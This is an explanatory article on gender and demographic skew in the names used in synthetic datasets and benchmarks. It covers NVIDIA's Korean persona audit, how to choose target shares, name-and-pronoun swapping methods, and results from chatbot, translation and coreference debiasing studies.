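Developers can keep a model from overusing certain names by choosing the names before the model writes anything. NVIDIA did this for Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of one million invented Korean adults that it released in April 2026. According to NVIDIA's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics with Synthetic Personas*, a statistical model generated the profiles using name data from the Supreme Court of Korea and population data from the national statistics service. The language model Gemma 4 31B then wrote the descriptions.

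Bae extracted the names from the descriptions and found that they fitted the characters' ages. Old-fashioned names such as Yeong-ja and Sun-ja made up 13.95% of the names of people born before 1950, but only 0.25% for those born between 1990 and 2007. The shares of the four most common surnames were within half a percentage point of their shares in the 2015 census. This agreement is partly a check that the sampling worked, since the first names came from the same court records, but it also shows that Gemma kept the names it was given.

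Occupations were much less accurate. The table shows women's share of four types of job.

| Type of job | Personas | Official statistics | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% | 3.0 |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% | 2.2 |
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% | 0.8 |

The overall share of women in the personas is accurate, but the link between gender and occupation is too weak. Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 for the personas and 0.36 for the official figures. Sorting the job titles differently narrowed this gap but did not close it. The likely reason is that, according to the dataset's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently, with no interactions. Other combinations of attributes were also unrealistic. For example,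 only 1.1% of the men aged 19 to 25 were on active military duty, while Bae estimates 26% to 29% for Korean men aged 19 to 22, most of whom face conscription.

This is nearly the reverse of the ten-model study, where the overall share of women was wrong but the order of the occupations was roughly right. Counting all the women's and men's names would have revealed the wrong share but not the wrong order. To detect both errors, researchers need to compare the names within each occupation as well as across the whole dataset.

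Errors in a set of personas can spread, because NVIDIA recommends reusing the personas across the stages of training a model and has used them to train its own Nemotron models. The size of the errors varies by country. Bae's figures for the American version imply that about half of its construction labourers are women, compared with about 4% in official statistics. In the French version, all six occupational groups were close enough to the official labour-force figures to pass the same test.

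## Changing the names in a dataset and checking the result

A developer who finds a skew can change the names, but first has to decide what mix of people the dataset should contain. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, six language models each invented a US chief executive 30 times, and 77% to 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and equal shares would make them 50.0%, but none of these figures is automatically the right target.

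### Choosing a target

Suppose a company has a benchmark of 1,000 maths problems, each with one named character, and wants to cover three groups. Group A is 80% of the national population, B is 18% and C is 2%. Among the company's expected users, the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a model that gets 90% of group C's problems right.

| Target | A | B | C | Margin for C |
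|---|---|---|---|---|
| National population | 800 | 180 | 20 | ±13 points |
| Expected users | 500 | 400 | 100 | ±6 points |
| Equal shares | 334 | 333 | 333 | ±3 points |
| At least 200 per group | 600 | 200 | 200 | ±4 points |

*Who Should Be Generated?* argues that anyone who sets a target should explain whose representation counts, and why, before choosing how to divide the shares. For ordinary characters in a named country, the paper counts the country's residents and weights each person equally, so the target shares match the population shares. It accepts that a system built for a particular audience or language community could justify using a different population.

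The paper argues that the demographics of invented workers shouldn't by default match those of people who currently hold the same jobs. The workforce reflects barriers to education and promotion as well as discrimination, so copying its demographics makes sense only if the aim is to reproduce the workforce, as in a labour-market simulation or a historical reconstruction. This seems right for crowdsourced stories too, since the chief executives invented for them aren't a sample of real ones.

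A drawback of equal shares is that they depend on how finely someone divides the groups. If the company split group A in two, each of the four groups would get 250 problems. The old group A's share of the benchmark would rise from a third to half, although nothing about its members had changed.

Oversampling is easiest to justify in a benchmark, because weighting can undo its effect on the overall score. Suppose a model gets 92% of group A's problems right, 88% of B's and 70% of C's. With at least 200 problems per group, its raw score is 86.8%. Weighting these results by population gives 0.80 × 92% + 0.18 × 88% + 0.02 × 70% = 90.8%. The company can report that figure and still measure group C's accuracy fairly precisely. Oversampling to remedy past exclusion needs more explanation. *Who Should Be Generated?* would require supporters of this kind of oversampling to state which groups should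 gain, by how much and why.

### Swapping names and pronouns together

Early attempts to balance gender in training text changed words such as "man" and "woman" but left names unchanged. Lu and colleagues, for example, copied a text, swapped the gendered words in the copy, and trained on both versions. They didn't swap words that referred to a named person, to avoid sentences in which Elizabeth becomes "he".

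Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, point out that this can strengthen a stereotype. If a text describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he", the copy does the same, so the model gets the link between "he" and "executive" twice. Their solution is to swap the names as well:

1. Take the 2,500 most common names for each gender in the Social Security births file.
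2. Pair each woman's name with a man's name that is about as common and about as strongly tied to one gender. An algorithm finds the set of pairs with the smallest total difference.
3. For each document, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap all the paired names and gendered words in the document, so that names and pronouns still agree.
4. Use a tagger to avoid changing words such as "rose" and "mark" when they aren't names.

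Both parts of the matching are necessary. If Taylor were paired with John, a male Taylor would become John while his pronouns became female. If James were paired with the much rarer Sybil, Sybil would appear mostly in sentences originally written about men, and a model could treat the name as another sign of a male context.

The coin-toss method replaces the original document instead of adding a copy. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for reducing bias, calls this one-sided swapping and keeping both versions two-sided swapping. Two-sided swapping doubles the amount of text and makes almost every word appear an even number of times, which never happens in natural writing.

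A coin toss always brings the expected gender split to 50%. For another target, the chance of swapping each document should be

chance of swapping = (target share − current share) ÷ (1 − 2 × current share)

If women are 40% of the characters and the target is 51%, the share of documents to swap is 0.11 ÷ 0.20 = 55%. Swapping can't raise women's share above 60% in this dataset, because swapping every document would reverse the original split.

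Changing just enough men into women would also reach 51%, but would leave most of the stereotypes in place. Suppose 1,000 stories have one character each, and sport appears in 30% of the women's stories and 50% of the men's.

| | Women's share | Women's stories about sport | Men's stories about sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| 110 men, chosen at random, become women | 51% | 34% | 50% |
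| 55% of all stories, chosen at random, are swapped | 51% | 43% | 41% |

Recounting the names would give the same result for both corrected versions, but the random swap is better if the aim is to stop a model from linking men with sport.

### Other methods and what they break

Swapping names in pairs doesn't reduce repetition. If Tom appears 240 times and is paired with Anna, deciding each swap by coin toss produces about 120 Toms and 120 Annas. Drawing a new name for each character from a reference table solves this, because each name appears roughly as often as it does in the population. The draw should match the character's age and setting as well as gender, and the character must keep the same name throughout the story.

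For a benchmark, several random draws of names are better than one. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) replaced phrases such as "the Indian family" with names typical of each nationality, using lists of ten names for each combination of nationality and gender. It made three versions of every question, each with a different random draw, for a total of 9,240. Comparing the versions helps separate the effect of a group from that of one unusual name.

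Another option is to pay workers to write new stories and give them the names to use. This avoids most of the errors that automatic replacement causes, but it takes more text. A collection of 1,000 stories would need about 225 new stories about women to go from 40% women to 51%, while replacement would change only 110 existing stories. Workers may also write stereotypes to fit the names they receive.

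Placeholders such as "Person 1" remove the names altogether. They suit tasks where names carry no information, but training on them doesn't expose the model to real names. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) warns that the model may therefore still link names with gender when it processes ordinary text.

Any automatic replacement can damage a text:

- Real people. A question about Abraham Lincoln's presidency has no correct answer if the name becomes Abigail Lincoln. Names of real people should normally stay.
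- Puns and explanations. A story in which parents name their daughter Rose after a flower stops making sense if she becomes James.
- Family relations. Tom Jr. can't keep his suffix if his father becomes Anna, and two sisters may end up with different surnames.
- Bodies. Words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no male counterpart, so a swapped story can describe something impossible.
- Cultural details. A girl celebrating her quinceañera, a Latin American fifteenth birthday, would be an odd match for the name Ingrid.
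- Grammar. "Her" can become "his" or "him", depending on the sentence.

Language models can catch some of these problems. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) gives a model a list of possible replacements and asks it to choose one that fits the grammar and context. In the paper's example, the list for "young" in "young researcher" includes both "senior" and "oldmen", and "senior" is the right choice. People should still read a sample of the results, since a fluent sentence can be false.

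Careful checking can remove a lot of text. For *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) took 2,585 passages, mostly from fiction, and swapped the characters' names and genders. Three people labelled each version, and the researchers discarded passages if a swap contradicted common knowledge or changed the answer. After they also excluded real people and balanced the genders, 1,002 passages remained.

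### Swapped names in word vectors

Hall Maudslay's team tested their method on news articles and Wikipedia. They trained an older kind of model that gives each word a single fixed vector, then took the 1,000 words most strongly associated with one gender before the change. If these words still clustered by gender after the change, the bias remained in an indirect form.

The grouping weakened by 58% for the news articles and 39% for Wikipedia, more than with any method that didn't swap names. But much of the gender information remained in the Wikipedia model, where a classifier could still identify the original gender association of 88.9% of the words it was tested on.

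The results were also weak on the one test that used first names directly. It measured whether men's names were closer to words about careers and women's names closer to words about family. In the news model, the difference fell only from 1.74 to 1.45 standard deviations. This may be because the men's names in the test included Mike, Steve and Bill. Birth records list many men with these nicknames as Michael, Stephen or William, so the pairing may have matched the nicknames with women's names that are much rarer in the news.

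### Scrambled names in a chatbot

Smith and Williams tried a simpler method on BlenderBot. They trained it further on its own conversations after replacing the first speaker's name with a random one. They measured bias as before, as the number of percentage points by which a classifier's accuracy exceeded 50%. In a second test, they replaced the name with a description containing an adjective and a gendered noun such as "woman".

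| Version of BlenderBot | Bias with names | Bias with descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 points | 2.92 points |
| Further training, names unchanged | 1.10 points | 2.47 points |
| Further training, names scrambled | 0.15 points | 2.32 points |
| Further training, gendered word choices penalised | 0.34 points | 1.26 points |

The second row is the proper comparison for the scrambled version, because some of the improvement came from the extra training and the original model used different settings to generate its replies. Compared with the second row, scrambling cut the bias by 0.95 points when the speaker gave a name, but by only 0.15 points when the speaker gave a description. The model had mostly stopped linking names to gender, but its treatment of people described as women or men had changed little.

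The names in the main test came from the same list as the scrambled names, so the 0.15 could be too optimistic for other names. A separate test used 732 names from other sources, though some may also have been on the first list. It measured how unevenly the chatbot used words across groups defined by gender and ethnicity. This unevenness fell from 0.145 to 0.043 after training with scrambled names, but rose to 0.254 after the same training without scrambling. This is fairly good evidence that the benefit extended to names outside the original list.

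Scrambling the names didn't noticeably harm the conversations. Crowdworkers chose the scrambled version over the original about half the time, both when asked which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation and when asked which sounded more human.

Some users may not want a chatbot to ignore what their name suggests. Smith and Williams acknowledge that people could feel the system was erasing part of their identity, and propose that users might eventually choose whether it takes their name into account.

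### Three remedies for a fantasy game

Dinan and colleagues tested whether new text from workers could help with LIGHT, the fantasy game in which male characters outnumbered female ones. They tried three remedies:

- Word swaps. A program copied every conversation and swapped words such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".
- Targeted collection. Workers rewrote existing characters as the opposite gender and invented new ones. Other workers then wrote 507 conversations for these characters, with instructions to assume that women and men were equals.
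- Control labels. During training, a label told the model whether each reply contained male words, female words, both or neither. Developers could later use the labels to request a certain kind of reply.

Targeted collection brought the gendered characters close to balance, with 646 female and 608 male. But the new conversations added only about 6% to the dataset, so they had limited influence on the model.

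Without any remedy, the model mostly used male words even when the human reply contained only female ones. In one conversation, it introduced itself as Abigail and then said it was the king. Each remedy improved the balance, and combining all three worked best. People found it harder to guess the speaker's gender from the combined model's replies, but found its conversations just as engaging. A classifier rated 10.4% of its replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% for the original model and 13.0% for the human-written replies.

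The comparison favours the two models with control labels because, when the researchers scored the replies, only these models received a label showing which kinds of gendered words the human reply contained. The results are also only indirect evidence about names, since few of LIGHT's characters have one.

### More varied names, same gender shares

A translation system has to infer gender from names when the target language marks it. In German, for example, "developer" becomes "Entwicklerin" if the developer is called Gloria, but "Entwickler" if the developer is a man. Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022), in *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation*, replaced names in the training text with others of the same gender. They drew the new names at random from those already in the text, with equal probability, so rare names appeared in many more sentences.

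| Training set | Women's names correct | Men's names correct | Translation quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, 5.9 million sentence pairs | 51% → 79% | 96% → 93% | 38.1 → 38.3 |
| German, about 210,000 pairs | 1% → 15% | 99% → 96% | 19.8 → 19.5 |
| French, about 218,000 pairs | 2% → 16% | 100% → 97% | 25.4 → 25.5 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 100. The model became much better at handling women's names while its BLEU score hardly changed, so its translations did not get worse overall.

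The method didn't add any women to the training text, so the improvement must have come from training on women's names in more varied sentences. This suggests that repetition can harm a model separately from the effect of unequal group shares. Even with the largest training set, accuracy was 14 points lower for women's names than for men's, so Wang and colleagues overstate the result when they write that their method "effectively eliminates the problem".

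The method also made translations into Chinese less dependent on the person named. Some English words can be translated in a flattering or an unflattering way. For example, one online system described James as having formulated a plan and Alice as having fabricated one. In a model the researchers trained themselves, the share of flattering translations differed by 40 percentage points between the best- and worst-treated celebrities. Changing the names in the training text reduced the gap to 21 points.

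### Placeholders compared with real names

Xie and colleagues compared swapping names with replacing them with placeholders, using models that identify which person a pronoun refers to. Both methods also swapped gendered words in the training text.

To measure bias, the researchers calculated how often a model's answer changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, when they swapped the characters' genders. They then subtracted the rate for swaps between characters of the same gender, to account for the effect that any change of name has on the model.

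| Model | No change to training text | Placeholders | Name swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller version | 4.79 points | 2.30 points | 1.85 points |
| BERT, larger version | 2.30 points | 1.75 points | 1.30 points |
| SpanBERT, smaller version | 2.54 points | 2.54 points | 1.25 points |
| SpanBERT, larger version | 1.50 points | 1.45 points | 0.15 points |

Name swaps did better than placeholders for all four models. They lowered scores on a standard test of the same task by only 0.01 to 0.79 points out of 100. Real names therefore seem preferable to placeholders when a model will later process ordinary text.

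### Evidence from newer models

A brief search found no study that repeated the name-scrambling experiment on a model from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. Work on related methods continues, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026). In their October 2026 audit, Bhetwal and colleagues leave reducing name bias to future work.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide the closest recent evidence in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of real text and biased text that the model had generated. The model became better at identifying men's occupations from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. The salaries it recommended rose for both, but more for men.

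In one version, the researchers asked for biographies without gender cues and made no attempt to balance them. Training on these biographies produced the largest disparities in hiring recommendations, so removing signs of gender was not a safe alternative. The researchers also tried three remedies, including one that masked words related to groups, and the results varied by task and type of bias. These experiments changed much more than names, so we can't tell from them how well name swaps would work on the same model.

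Many developers couldn't run such a test on the strongest models anyway. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that changing training data requires access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Developers who can use a model only through a company's online service can still change the names in a benchmark.

### Checks after the change

Before changing anything, researchers should set aside some names from each group for testing. They should also train a second model on the unchanged dataset, with the same settings and amount of training. Without this comparison, Smith and Williams would have credited scrambling with four times the improvement it made on descriptions.

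1. Recount the names. Use the original reference table, and check repetition as well as group shares. Count within topics or occupations too, since a correct total can hide the kind of stereotype in the sport example. Then read a sample for mismatched pronouns and damaged facts.
2. Test the names set aside. If a model treats women and men alike only when they have names from the changed training text, it has learned about those names and not about names in general.
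3. Measure accuracy on the task for each group. A steady overall score can hide a gain for one group and a loss for another, as it did in the translation study.
4. Test other signs of gender, such as pronouns, "my husband" or "I am a woman". If the bias remains there, the developer needs a remedy that also changes how the text describes women and men.

A changed benchmark needs its own version number, because old and new scores aren't comparable. Its makers should keep the original and run the same models on both. If a model scores 90% on the old version and 86% on the new one, they should check the questions it got wrong only on the new version before attributing the drop to the new names, because some of those questions may have become impossible to answer.
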